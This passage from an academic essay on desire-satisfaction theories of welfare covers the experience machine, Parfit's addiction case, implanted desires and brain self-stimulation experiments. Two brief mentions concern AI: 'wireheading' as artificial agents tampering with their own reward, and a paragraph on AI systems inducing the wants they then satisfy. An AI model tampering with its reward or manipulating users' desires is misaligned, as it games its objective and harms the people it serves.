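If belief is enough, Lena scores 10 + 8 + 6 = 24 in the machine, the highest score possible with these desires. She would have scored only 12 with a real novel, a real friend and her anxieties. The machine would be good for anyone who would otherwise know that some of her desires were frustrated. Requiring awareness partly leads to this result, since a failure that Lena would have known about lowers her score by 10 outside the machine but not inside it.

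Heathwood argues that the belief-based theory is a form of hedonism, which would explain why it makes the machine attractive again. On his view, to be pleased that something is the case is to want it for its own sake and believe that it is so. The belief doesn't have to be true. Al Gore, he says, took delight for a time in winning an election that he didn't win. If Heathwood is right about pleasure, believing that you are getting what you want and being pleased are the same thing, and the best desire theory and the best form of hedonism are the same theory.

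Life in the machine goes even better on the dissertation's version of the theory. Heathwood there counts only desires and beliefs that are before a person's mind. Otherwise our lives would improve continually just because we want not to be killed by a meteor in the next three seconds and believe that we won't be, which is absurd. But he counts both mediate and ultimate desires, because fathers can be happy to see A's without thinking about why they want them. Suppose the machine simulates Olav's whole journey to the concert, and he thinks about each step as he completes it. He then gets 50 for the five imaginary steps and 10 for hearing the imaginary singer.

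Belief-based theories also imply that a comforting lie can do a person as much good as the truth. If a dying man asks to be buried at sea and his family promise to do it, he benefits from believing them. Nothing they do after his death changes how well his life went. Heathwood accepts this and adds that the family may still have an obligation to carry out his wishes, but it would have to come from something other than his welfare.

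Heathwood defends his view against the machine in a similar way. He thinks that a deceived person can be very well off, and that we judge her life unfavourably because it does poorly on other scales, such as dignity, virtue or achievement. This fits Lena's novel quite well, since we could say that she is well off but has achieved nothing. It fits her friendship less well. If she has always wanted a close friend and has never had one, that seems bad for *her*, and the problem isn't a lack of dignity or achievement.

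For readers who insist that deception lowers welfare, Heathwood offers a revised theory on which the satisfaction is worth more when the belief is true. Suppose that true beliefs make it worth *k* times as much. If Lena has probability *p* of satisfying a desire of intensity *i* outside the machine, and would know whether she had succeeded, her expected score is *pki* − (1 − *p*)*i*. In the machine she gets *i*. She does better outside when

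$$p > \frac{2}{k+1}.$$

With no bonus for truth, *k* is 1 and she never does better outside the machine. If true beliefs count double, she does better outside only if her chance of success is more than two in three. A larger bonus lowers the threshold, but someone with poor enough prospects would still gain from imagining that she had a friend instead of trying to make one. On the simple theory, imaginary success does not satisfy her desire to have a friend.

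### Should a desire theory have such a condition?

Fehige and Wessels argue against adding any condition of this kind to the desire theory. A person wants the world to be a certain way. If it is that way, she has what she wanted, and it would be odd for a theory based on her desires to require anything more.

One way to develop this argument is to ask whether she wants to know that she has succeeded. If she does, the theory can count this as a separate desire. If she doesn't, it is hard to see why her knowing should matter. Suppose a composer has written one string quartet and badly wants somebody to perform it. He can't bear to hear about performances of his own work, so he sends the score to an orchestra abroad and asks them never to write back. Some of the players perform the quartet, and it goes well. The performance is at least plausibly good for him, although he neither knows nor believes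 that it happened.

A defender of the awareness requirement can reply that it is meant to pick out which of people's satisfied desires affect how their own lives go, not to describe what they want. Desire theorists already leave out mediate desires without thinking that they have abandoned the theory. And separate desires to know can't explain every case. The man who loves primes may have accepted that nobody can count the atoms, and may not want to know the answer, but he still seems to gain nothing when the number is prime.

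This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that awareness is the right condition. The composer is no more aware of the performance than the other man is of the atoms, yet he seems to benefit. Perhaps this is because the quartet is his own work, while the number of atoms has nothing to do with anything he has done. If so, a satisfied desire may need some connection with a person's life to benefit him, but that connection doesn't have to be awareness. The awareness requirement also needs a different justification from the rule about mediate desires, which rests on a fact about the person's own desires.

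Suppose people subtly mock you, but you never notice and it never affects your experience, even indirectly. *Confusing Welfare and Happiness* (2009), a discussion on a philosophy blog, argues that your life is then going no worse *for you*, because it is hard to make sense of those words without referring to your experience. A desire theorist can make sense of them by saying that the mockery is bad for you because you are the one who wanted respect. The discussion anticipates this answer and rejects it on the grounds that desire theories have decisive problems of their own.

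### What people choose in surveys

Nozick assumed that people would refuse to plug in because they care about reality. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) suggested that they might instead refuse because of *status quo bias*, a tendency to prefer whatever situation they are already in. To test this, he asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave.

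He divided the students into three groups of 24. He told one group nothing about their lives outside, and 54% of them wanted to leave. He told another group that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and only 13% wanted to leave. He told the last group that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and half wanted to leave.

If people simply preferred reality, many more should have left, at least for Monaco. De Brigard concludes that they prefer the life they are used to. But this status quo bias can't be the whole explanation, since about half of those who knew nothing about their real lives were willing to leave the life they were used to. The groups were also small, and with 24 people, a result of 54% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Still, the difference between the prison group and the other two is large enough to be hard to attribute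 to chance.

The prison result is compatible with people caring about reality. Lena cared a great deal about writing a real novel, and the machine was still better for her than a prison where she couldn't write one. The students who turned down Monaco are more of a challenge to Nozick, but even they may have been thinking of the friends and family they remembered, whom they wouldn't find there.

Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to remove the status quo from the story altogether. His subjects read about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for the rest of his life. Weijers asked them which choice would be best for Boris himself, leaving aside his family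 and society and assuming the machine works perfectly.

Cosker-Rowland (2017) gives the results in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, a reply to De Brigard and Weijers. Of 82 people, 54.5% said that Boris should choose the machine. When Weijers gave Nozick's original story to 79 people, only 16% said that they would plug in. Much of the usual resistance to the machine therefore seems to depend on how Nozick tells the story. But the two stories differ in several ways, including that one is about a stranger and the other about oneself, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the status quo. The result for Boris doesn't help hedonists either, because close to half of the subjects chose reality for him although he had enjoyed himself far more in the machine.

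People may also refuse the machine because they worry that it will break down or dislike the idea of electrodes in their brains. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, therefore compared it with less invasive alternatives. In their experiments, 29% of people were willing to use the machine, 53% were willing to take a pill that would give them pleasant experiences, and 89% were willing to take a pill that would improve their overall functioning. The difference between the first two figures suggests that the tank and electrodes put some people off.

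The last figure fits the desire theorist's explanation. People don't seem to mind altering their brains if it helps them do what they want, but they are more reluctant when they get only the experience. The comparison isn't conclusive, since a pill that improves functioning may also seem safer and more like ordinary medicine.

Kelly Inglis (2021) asked about a machine that gives everyone pure pleasure with no simulated world, much as an electrode in the brain might. Only 5.3% of respondents thought this would be a good future. But they may have been judging what would be good for humanity rather than for each person in the machine.

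De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues that risk aversion may also influence people's decisions about the machine. He points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. But these users know that the world is virtual, and many of the characters they meet are controlled by real people. If Lena made a friend there, the friendship would be real, so these users may be satisfying the desires that Nozick's machine would frustrate.

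Most of these surveys asked people what they would choose, which isn't the same as what would be good for them. A mother might refuse the machine because her children need her, even if she thought she would be better off inside. The question about Boris comes closer, because it is about what is best for him. But the story leaves open whether Boris wants real friends and real achievements or only pleasant days. On a desire theory, the answer depends on which he wants, so people who disagree about Boris may be imagining him with different desires.

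A desire theorist can still use the surveys as evidence of what people want. If most of us cared only about our experiences, her theory, unchanged, would imply that the machine is good for most of us. She would still have to decide how to treat status quo bias. Someone who stays in the machine because she loves her life there has a desire that counts. But if she stays only because she is disposed to leave things as they are, and the life holds no appeal for her, then on Heathwood's later view staying does her no good.

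## Implanted desires: changing what a person wants instead of the world

Nozick's machine leaves Lena wanting a real novel and gives her only the experience of having written one. Suppose instead that a drug leaves the world as it is and makes her want never to have written anything. She hasn't written anything, so her new desire is satisfied as soon as she has it. Nobody has deceived her, and what she wants is really the case. Desire theorists therefore can't object to the drug in the way they object to the machine.

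### A craving every morning

The best-known case of this kind comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit supposes that you accept a summative theory and offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire isn't unpleasant in itself, but it would become very painful if you went an hour without the drug. He will give you all the drug you need, so this will never happen. The injections feel neither good nor bad, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

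If the desire has intensity 10 and you live another 40 years, you will satisfy it on about 14,600 mornings, for a total of 146,000. Lena's novel, her friend and her enjoyment were worth at most 24 together. This comparison is unfair because it counts each of Lena's desires once and the craving every day. If we score both by the day, as we did with the smoker, Lena's best possible day is worth 24 without the drug and 34 with it.

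The supply doesn't have to be reliable. Suppose it fails one morning in five, and your desire not to be in pain has an intensity of 10. Without the drug, you get 10 a day for being pain-free. With it, you get 20 on a good morning and −20 on a bad one, which averages 12. So the formula still ranks taking the drug higher, although you will be in agony about 70 times a year.

Parfit thinks it implausible that he would benefit you by addicting you to a drug and then supplying it, and it is hard to disagree. The rule that mediate desires don't count can explain this if you want each injection only to avoid the pain of going without. But as Heathwood points out, a compulsive desire can also be ultimate, and the rule doesn't exclude a desire to have the injection for its own sake.

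Parfit himself suggests counting only *global* desires, which are about one's life as a whole or some part of it considered as a whole. You would probably rather live without the drug than have a lifetime of cravings that you promptly satisfy. If only that preference counts, the injection is bad for you, no matter how many mornings you wake with a craving and satisfy it.

Heathwood objects that this brings back a problem the summative theory had solved. He imagines a runaway trolley heading for five workers. You can divert it, but only onto the track where you are standing. You decide that five people matter more than one, and you pull the lever. This was what you most wanted, yet it clearly wasn't best for *you*. A summative theorist can explain why, since your death deprives you of all the desires you would have gone on to form and satisfy. Someone who counts only global desires can't give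 this explanation. If you preferred the short life that ends in saving the workers, her theory seems to imply that that life was better for you.

She could perhaps borrow Barrett's idea that a desire counts only if you have it for your own sake. You pulled the lever for the workers' sake, but you would refuse the drug for your own. Another weakness of global desires is that a drug could change them too. If the injection also made you prefer the life of an addict as a whole, Parfit's suggestion would count in favour of the injection, at least if the preferences you have afterwards are the ones that matter.

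Heathwood's solution is to count only desires of genuine attraction. He suspects that Parfit's addict has no enthusiasm for the drug and just feels compelled to take it, in which case satisfying the desire does him no good. If the injection does appeal to the addict, Heathwood accepts that the drug benefits him, even if he wishes he weren't addicted. Real addicts tend to need increasing doses, become ill, worry about running out and neglect other things. Since none of this happens in Parfit's story, Heathwood thinks even the word "addict" may bias us. Parfit's offer is more like introducing a friend to a new dish or a hobby that he comes to love.

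But people enjoy their hobbies, and Parfit stipulates that the injections aren't pleasant. If Heathwood is right about how attraction and pleasure are connected, an injection that appeals to the addict while he is having it must also give him pleasure. The comparison with a hobby may be correct, but it applies to a different drug from Parfit's.

### The purple tree

Fehige and Wessels describe a case that involves no injection. A certain tree is already purple, and someone plants in a person the desire that it be purple. She will never think about the tree. On the simple formula, her gain equals the intensity of her new desire. Fehige has a similar case in which people paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red, then give Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. He asks whether they have really done her a favour.

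On Yu's account of desire, someone can have a desire about a thing she never thinks of. It is enough that she *would* feel enthusiastic about the purple tree if she thought of it, and a pill could presumably give her that disposition.

A theory that counts only the satisfied desires a person knows are satisfied would exclude the tree, just as it excludes the stranger's cure. It would still count the injections in Parfit's drug case, because the addict knows he has had them. We can also change the case so that the woman walks past the tree every morning and sees that it is purple. If this delights her, the pill may well have done her some good. If she only notices that it is the colour she wants and walks on, the pill seems to have done nothing for her. So her ignorance can't be the only thing that makes the original case strange.

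Fehige's explanation is that creating a desire and then satisfying it does a person no good. On the view he calls *antifrustrationism*, a frustrated desire is bad for the person who has it, but a satisfied one is merely not bad. Peter Singer compares this to keeping accounts, where creating an unsatisfied desire enters a debit and satisfying the desire cancels it. Someone who borrows £10 and pays it back is no richer than if she had never borrowed it. The table gives the scores on both sides for a planted desire of intensity 10.

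| What happens | A satisfied desire is a gain | A satisfied desire is no loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody plants the desire | 0 | 0 |
| Someone plants it and it is satisfied | 10 | 0 |
| Someone plants it and it is frustrated | −10 | −10 |
| Value of satisfying it once she has it | 20 | 10 |

Both sides agree that it is bad to plant a desire that will be frustrated, and that once someone has a desire, she is better off if it is satisfied. An addict is better off with his morning dose than without it, but this doesn't show that becoming an addict was good for him.

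The debit view has pessimistic consequences. Suppose Lena writes her novel and makes her friend, but is too anxious to enjoy her days. She scores 0 for the novel and the friend and −6 for the missing enjoyment, so it would have been better for her never to have been born. If she enjoyed her days as well, her life would be exactly as good for her as no life at all. Fehige is willing to accept this, but few others are. The view also makes it hard to say what some people lose by dying. A newborn baby has no plans for the future, and a heartbroken teenager has none for a while. On the debit view, the desires they would have formed and satisfied later would have added nothing to the value of their lives.

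The debit view gives us no reason to implant desires, but it makes removing them look very attractive. If Lena badly wants to write a novel, she can get from −10 to 0 by writing it or by taking a pill that makes her stop caring, and the view ranks these equally. Someone who rejected Parfit's drug because it changes what people want instead of helping them get it is unlikely to accept that result.

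### Wanting one's desires satisfied

*Inducing Desire Satisfactions* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, traces the idea that a new satisfied desire is a gain to a tempting argument. We want many different things, but we want all of our desires to be satisfied. So we ultimately want satisfaction, and the particular things are only means to it or ways of having it. If this were right, tea, novels and friends would all be objects of mediate desires, and the drug would be a shortcut to what we ultimately wanted. Giving someone a strong desire to count blades of grass, and a lawn so that she could satisfy it, would also make her better off.

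According to the post, the argument depends on an ambiguity in the claim that we want our desires to be satisfied. Let *W(x)* mean that I want it to be the case that *x*. The claim could then mean either of two things:

$$\text{(1)}\quad \text{for every } x,\ \text{if } W(x) \text{ then } W(x)$$

$$\text{(2)}\quad W\big(\text{for every } x,\ \text{if } W(x) \text{ then } x\big)$$

According to (1), I want each of the things I want, which is trivially true of everyone. According to (2), I also have a further desire to get whatever I happen to want. This is a substantial claim about my psychology, and it doesn't follow from (1). Similarly, a woman can want each of her three children to thrive without having a general wish for there to be thriving children, let alone wanting a fourth child.

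The argument needs something stronger than (2). Someone who wants nothing gets whatever she wants, so a person who had only the desire described in (2) would have no reason to take Parfit's drug. She could avoid disappointment just as well by wanting less. She would have a reason to take it only if she wanted there to be *more* satisfied desires. So even people who have a general desire to get what they want may be closer to the debit view than to the summative theory.

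Some people seem to have a general desire that they or others get whatever they turn out to want. One commenter on the post says he wants his children to get whatever they want. He also wants to get what he will want when he retires, though he doesn't yet know what that will be. The author replies that this holds only within limits. You wouldn't want your son to get what he wanted if he wanted to be a serial killer, and few parents would let a mad scientist turn their child into someone supremely satisfied by counting blades of grass. We want people to do well by the goals they have now, and we trust that their later goals will develop from these in a way that makes sense, which an implanted desire does not.

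Another commenter objects that if your goals were different, you would be satisfied to have achieved those. The author agrees, but doesn't think it follows that you should find the prospect attractive now. A desire theorist who insists that changing your goals would "really" be better for you overrides your judgement about your own good, which is what desire theorists accuse objective-list theorists of doing.

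This removes one bad argument for the summative theory, but the theory doesn't depend on that argument. Its defender can say that satisfied desires are good for people whether or not they have any general wish for them, much as a hedonist can say that pleasure is good for people who don't care about it. Whether a desire theorist is entitled to say this depends on what she thinks is good for us.

### The tea, or wanting and having it

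If Nora wants tea and drinks some, a desire theorist could say that the good thing is her drinking the tea, or that it is the combination of her wanting to drink tea and drinking it. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, calls these the *object view* and the *combo view*. They can agree about how well off everyone is, since anyone who has something they want also has the combination, but they differ about why. On the object view, drinking tea is good for Nora because she wants it, while on the combo view, her wanting it is part of what is good for her.

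Van Weelden argues that the combo view loses what made desire theories attractive. Nora probably cares about tea and not about the combination of wanting tea and drinking it. She may be indifferent to that combination, but on the combo view it is good for her anyway, as if satisfied desires were the only item on an objective list. One could reply that the combination is good for Nora because she also wants her desires to be satisfied, but then one would have to explain why satisfying that desire is good for her, and so on without end.

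Van Weelden argues that a theory's explanation of value matters even when its totals agree with another theory's. The example is a theory on which something is good for a person if and only if the actor William Shatner wants it for her. If Shatner wants everyone to get what they want, this theory will agree with the desire theory about everybody, but it is still absurd because it gives the wrong explanation of why things are good for people.

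Heathwood and others defend the combo view. One reason to accept it is the principle that whether something is good in itself depends only on what that thing is like. A cup of tea that Nora wants may be just like one she doesn't want, so the value seems to belong to the combination of the tea and her desire for it. Van Weelden answers that on any theory, being good *for* someone involves a relation to that person, so it isn't surprising if Nora's attitude makes the difference.

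The combo view makes implanting desires look quite natural. On this view, the good thing has two parts, a desire and its object, so if you already have one, you can complete the good thing by adding the other. The tree is already purple, so all that is missing is someone who wants it to be. On the object view, by contrast, a purple tree isn't good for anyone until someone wants one, and it is unclear why we should look for such a person.

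Still, the object view doesn't by itself give us a reason to refuse the drug. Once you are addicted, you want the injections, so each one is good for you on the object view. The totals don't change, so your life as an addict still has the higher one. To avoid this result, a desire theorist has to take a position on desires that don't exist yet.

### The desires a person already has

John Rawls complained that people who measure a good life by satisfied desires must be ready to give up their loyalties and attachments whenever different ones would bring more satisfaction. Brian Barry replied in 1989 that a desire theorist can think it good for people to get what they actually want without wanting as many satisfied desires as possible. She can be neutral about giving people new desires that will be satisfied. Barry modelled this view on a slogan about population, that we should make people happy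 but be neutral about making happy people.

The two positions got their current names in 2023. On the *reactive* view, one can benefit people only by satisfying desires they already have. On the *proactive* view, one can also benefit them by creating new desires that will be satisfied. The reactive view gives the right result about the drug and the tree, and it fits the thought that desires set a standard for the world to meet. Adjusting the desires to get satisfaction seems like cheating, like moving the furniture to make one's beliefs about where it is true. But the proactive view explains why it is kind to introduce a friend to a hobby, and why someone who cares about almost nothing seems to be missing out.

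The reactive view is hard to build into a theory of well-being. Suppose Ana has no interest in the accordion, but on Friday a hypnotist is going to make her want one. Getting an accordion on Saturday will surely be good for her, however she came to want it. A friend who knows about the hypnotist but can't stop him does Ana a favour by ordering an accordion on Thursday. Yet the reactive view implies that the hypnotist does her no favour if he supplies both the desire and the accordion. A defender of the view must explain why Ana is no better off than if he had left her alone, even though the accordion is good for her on Saturday.

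The debit view can handle this, because it implies that the accordion only cancels a debit the hypnotist created. Someone who finds that view too pessimistic might instead ignore desires with the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis. But then getting the accordion does nothing for Ana on Saturday, although she longs for it. They could also count only the desires she has at the time we are asking about. This explains why the hypnosis isn't good for her on Thursday, but it implies that her friend's order isn't good for her then either. It also implies that a young man who doesn't care about his old age has no self-interested reason to save for it.

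A subtler proposal is to use Ana's actual desires to judge every life she might have led. Suppose the hypnotist has made her want an accordion and she now has one. If he had given her the accordion without hypnotising her, she would have been just as well off by the standard of her actual desires, so the hypnosis gained her nothing. But this proposal implies that the accordion would have been good for her in that other life, even though she wouldn't have wanted it and would never have played it.

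The last option is to say that a desire doesn't count from the point of view of a person who is deciding whether it will exist, but does count from everyone else's. The hypnotist then can't claim to be doing Ana a favour, while her friend can. But it is strange that how well off Ana is should differ from one judge to another. Ana also can't stop the hypnotist, so the new desire counts from her own point of view, and she should welcome the hypnosis as a benefit. That is an odd result for a view meant to protect people from having others decide what they want.

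Dale Dorsey therefore restricts *reasons* rather than well-being. Yu discusses Dorsey's main example, a pilot called Faith who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last set of tests, which she would pass, or swallow a pill that permanently replaces her ambition with an equally strong desire to be the Earth-bound pilot she already is. Either way, she ends up with one satisfied desire of the same strength, so the theory seems to imply that the choice makes no difference to her interests. Dorsey thinks that her reasons of self-interest depend on what is good for her now, which includes being an astronaut but doesn't include being a pilot. On his view, she can't have such reasons to change what will count as good for her.

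Yu replies that people sometimes do have a reason to change their desires. Suppose a man desperately wants to be taller, but nothing can be done about his height. Becoming content with it, if he could, would be good for him, which seems to give him a reason to try. The same goes for someone who wants to be a violinist but has no musical talent and would thrive as an engineer. Dorsey can deny this only by saying that a person can lack a self-interested reason to do what would make her better off.

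### Faith's other desires

Yu thinks the summative theory never implied that Faith should be indifferent. As with the stranger on the train, Yu looks for desires that a real person in her situation would have. A long-held ambition is usually part of who someone is, and people tend to want to keep such desires. A lifelong Red Sox fan wants the team to win and also wants to go on caring whether it does. People also dislike changing their minds by artificial means. You would probably be glad to find that your friends had taught you to love classical music, but at least a little worried if a medicine had done it. Finally, Faith probably wants a meaningful life, and it isn't very meaningful to work towards something for years and drop it at the last minute for no reason.

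Any one of these desires is enough to break the tie. Yu gives Faith's ambition a strength of 5 and her desire to keep it a strength of 3. If she becomes an astronaut, she gets 5 + 3 = 8. If she takes the pill, she gets 5 for being a pilot and −3 for losing her ambition, for a total of 2.

A critic can make the pill stronger by adding an opposite desire, here the desire to be rid of the ambition. The table shows the results. Its last row isn't Yu's and uses the requirement, which Heathwood accepts, that a desire counts only while the person still has it.

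| What the pill does besides replacing her ambition | Astronaut | Pill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 8 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Adds an opposite desire of strength 3 | 8 | 5 − 3 + 3 = 5 |
| Adds an opposite desire of strength 6 | 8 | 5 − 3 + 6 = 8 |
| Adds an opposite desire of strength 3 and removes the desire to keep her ambition | 8 | 5 + 3 = 8 |

Yu accepts the tie in the third row. Faith may still have a reason of self-respect, if not of self-interest, to stand by her commitments. Yu also accepts that Faith should be indifferent if she has no hidden desires, and compares her to a child who wants chocolate ice cream but could just as easily come to want vanilla and get that. Nobody thinks the child has to keep wanting chocolate.

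The comparison with ice cream is persuasive, but the fourth row is a problem because a pill that can remove a lifelong ambition can presumably also remove the wish to keep that ambition. Yu's result then depends on whether a desire that Faith no longer has can still count against the pill.

Hidden desires also explain only part of what is wrong with Parfit's drug. You probably want not to depend on a drug. Suppose you want this every day with intensity 8. Becoming an addict moves you from 8 to −8 for that desire, a loss of 16, which outweighs the 10 you get from the injection. But whoever plants a desire can also decide how strong it is. If the craving has an intensity of 20, the drug is good for you again. Yu would presumably accept this, as in Faith's case, but a stronger craving hardly seems to make Parfit's offer more generous.

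*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a post on an internet forum, suggests leaving the matter to the person. It discusses a pill that would replace the philosopher Richard Arneson's attachments to his family, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking with others that would give him more subjective well-being. If he cares more about that well-being than about all of these attachments together, it isn't for anyone else to say that he shouldn't take the pill. But if he cares more about the attachments, the pill wouldn't be better for him, according to the post. This treats (2), or something like it, as an ordinary desire that some people have and others don't. That seems right for Faith *before* she has taken the pill, but it doesn't tell us how to compare her judgement with that of the contented pilot she would become, who would be just as sure that she had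 chosen well.

### Learning to want little

What people want can also change without a pill or hypnosis. People who live in poverty or under oppression may learn not to want what they can't have. Philosophers call the resulting desires *adaptive preferences*. Fehige and Wessels discuss the example of literacy. Someone who grew up where learning to read was out of the question may have no wish to read, so her illiteracy frustrates no desire to read. Most of us think it would still be good for her to learn.

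Unlike the drug case, this case suggests that giving people new desires can benefit them. If it can't, it seems we can't benefit this woman by sending her to a school that would make her love books. If it can, it is harder to say what is wrong with Parfit's offer. On the debit view, school may even be bad for her. Suppose all her present desires are satisfied, and at school she also comes to want to be a teacher (intensity 10) and to travel (8). If she becomes a teacher but doesn't travel, her total falls from 0 to −8.

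The distinction between ultimate and mediate desires provides part of the answer. The woman may not want to read, but she wants her children to be healthy, with intensity 8, and a fair price for her crop, with intensity 6. Suppose that reading medicine labels raises the chance that her children stay healthy from 80% to 90%, and reading contracts raises her chance of a fair price from 50% to 90%. By the earlier calculation, learning to read is worth 2 × 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 6 × 0.4 = 6.4 to her, even if she gains no new ultimate desires. She doesn't want to read because she has never had reason to see reading as a means to what she wants, but on the rule that mediate desires don't count, the absence of this one makes no difference. The addict's injections, by contrast, serve nothing that he wanted before.

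This doesn't cover everything people get from reading. It also fails if the woman's ultimate desires have adapted as well, so that she wants only to obey her husband or no longer minds being cheated. A proactive theorist can still say that school would be good for her if it gave her enough new desires she could satisfy. But if a pill produced the same total desire satisfaction by making her want her present life more strongly, the theorist would have to call the pill just as good.

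Discounting all adaptive preferences would go too far, because nearly everyone's desires adapt to their circumstances. Children give up wanting to be astronauts, and a man who learns to accept his height hasn't been wronged. Even where the circumstances were unjust, the woman still benefits from a roof that doesn't leak if a dry house is one of the few things she has learned to hope for. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood argues that "artificially aroused" and "poorly cultivated" desires either aren't defective or are defective only in a way that his theory can allow. Applying this to the woman, a desire theorist can say that getting what she wants is good for her in itself, but that she could have had a much better life with other desires. This is plausible in the case of her roof, but it relies on the proactive view to explain why the other life would have been better.

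Advertisers have long tried to create the desires that their products satisfy, and automated systems may now do the same for each person individually. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, observes that AI systems can persuade people and change their options while also responding to what they choose. Such a system could become very good at satisfying wants that it "helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". Economists often treat choices as evidence of what is good for people, but choices are much weaker evidence if the system responding to them also shaped them. If a video service first makes someone want short clips and then supplies them, her hours of viewing don't show that she is better off than before. Ruan proposes to measure value instead by what a system adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, which in effect abandons the desire theory. The argument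 is conceptual and doesn't estimate how much existing systems change what people want. A reactive theorist could accept Ruan's worry without accepting the proposal, by asking how well the service satisfies the desires people had before they used it.

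## Brain stimulation: animals and patients who could trigger their own reward system

Parfit's addict is imaginary, but real rats will press a lever for hours to get a weak electric current in their brains. James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, discovered this by accident in the early 1950s. He had meant to study a brain area that controls sleep, and was giving a rat brief shocks through an electrode while it wandered around an open space. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that it kept going back to where it had last been shocked. The word "wireheading", which people now also use for artificial agents that tamper with their own reward, alludes to experiments like the ones that followed.

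### Rats at the lever

For *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and his colleague Peter Milner implanted electrodes at various places in the brains of 15 rats. Each rat could press a large lever to send current to its own brain, and got nothing else for pressing. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the procedure. The current was available for three hours and then off for half an hour, and Olds and Milner counted the 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes, lists the results by site, including these:

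| Site of the electrode | Rats | Intervals with a press, current on | Intervals with a press, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |

The septal area lies deep in the brain, just above the hypothalamus. Rats with electrodes there pressed a lever in most intervals while the current was on and largely stopped when it was off. Current to the corpus callosum seems to have made no difference, and current to the medial geniculate seems to have been unpleasant, although one or two rats per site is weak evidence.

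These percentages count an interval with one press the same as an interval with fifty, so they don't show how fast the rats pressed. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives hourly rates. Without current, rats soon pressed five times an hour or less. With a rewarding electrode they pressed at least 200 times an hour, and at the best sites up to 7,000 times, or almost twice a second. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then went back to pressing at the same rate.

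Olds at first thought the rats might not be seeking the current, and that it might just trigger a compulsive movement in a small box with a pedal in it. He therefore put the pedal at the end of a maze. The rats' first run to it took over 100 seconds on average on the first day, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. Before each of those later runs, the rats had received no current since the day before, so fresh stimulation can't have triggered them. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet to get more stimulation. Well-fed rats put up with far more painful shocks for the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for food.

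### What was the rat after?

It is hard to deny that the rats in the maze were pursuing something, but their behavior doesn't show that it was pleasure. A rat would run the same maze if it wanted the current, or the act of pressing, without enjoying either. Pleasure is the simplest explanation, and Olds originally accepted it. *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015) credits him and Milner with having "brought pleasure into the brain".

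The current may also have acted on whatever normally makes a rat pursue food or sex. At some sites hunger made rats press more, and one rat pressed three times as often at a certain current when it was hungry. With an electrode in another area, a castrated rat pressed when it had been given testosterone and ignored the pedal when its hormone level fell. Stimulation could also create an appetite. Shizgal, in *Brain Stimulation Reward*, notes that at some of the sites where rats stimulate themselves, the current makes sated animals eat and drink again. If a rat wanted relief from hunger, it would be odd for it to work so hard to be made hungry.

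A few people have had electrodes similar to the rat's and, unlike the rat, could describe what they felt. José Delgado describes one, a man with narcolepsy, in a passage reproduced on HedWeb as *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*. For seventeen weeks the man carried a stimulator that counted how often he pressed each of several buttons. He pressed the septal one most. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and was often impatient and anxious. If he was pressing to reach orgasm, he was in Mara's position, getting the means over and over without the end. But the button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he may have pressed it simply for that relief. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a report on two patients, likewise concludes that people stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

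The psychiatrist Robert Heath reported a more enthusiastic patient, a 24-year-old man he called B-19. Heath was trying to cure him of depression and of his attraction to other men. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* says that B-19 stimulated himself about 1,500 times in a three-hour session. By Heath's account, he felt pleasure, alertness and warmth, and protested vigorously when the session ended. We have only Heath's word for what B-19 felt, and B-19 could hardly speak freely. He was in police custody when he agreed to take part, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality*.

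*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes the most troubling case. A 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain found that it also gave her erotic sensations. According to the account quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst point she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to make it stronger. She sometimes begged for limits on her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back.

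She evidently got some pleasure from the device, so electrodes can produce pleasure. But how much someone presses doesn't show how much she enjoys it. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* mentions a continuing disagreement about whether septal stimulation gave any pleasure or only a craving for more stimulation.

### Wanting and liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge has spent much of his career distinguishing wanting a reward from liking it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) uses both words in quotation marks. "Wanting" is a process that makes a reward attractive and depends on dopamine-related systems in the brain, while "liking" is the pleasure reaction to getting the reward. He separates both from desire in the everyday, cognitive sense, such as wanting to finish a degree. The three usually occur together,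 and "wanting" makes our cognitive desires more urgent.

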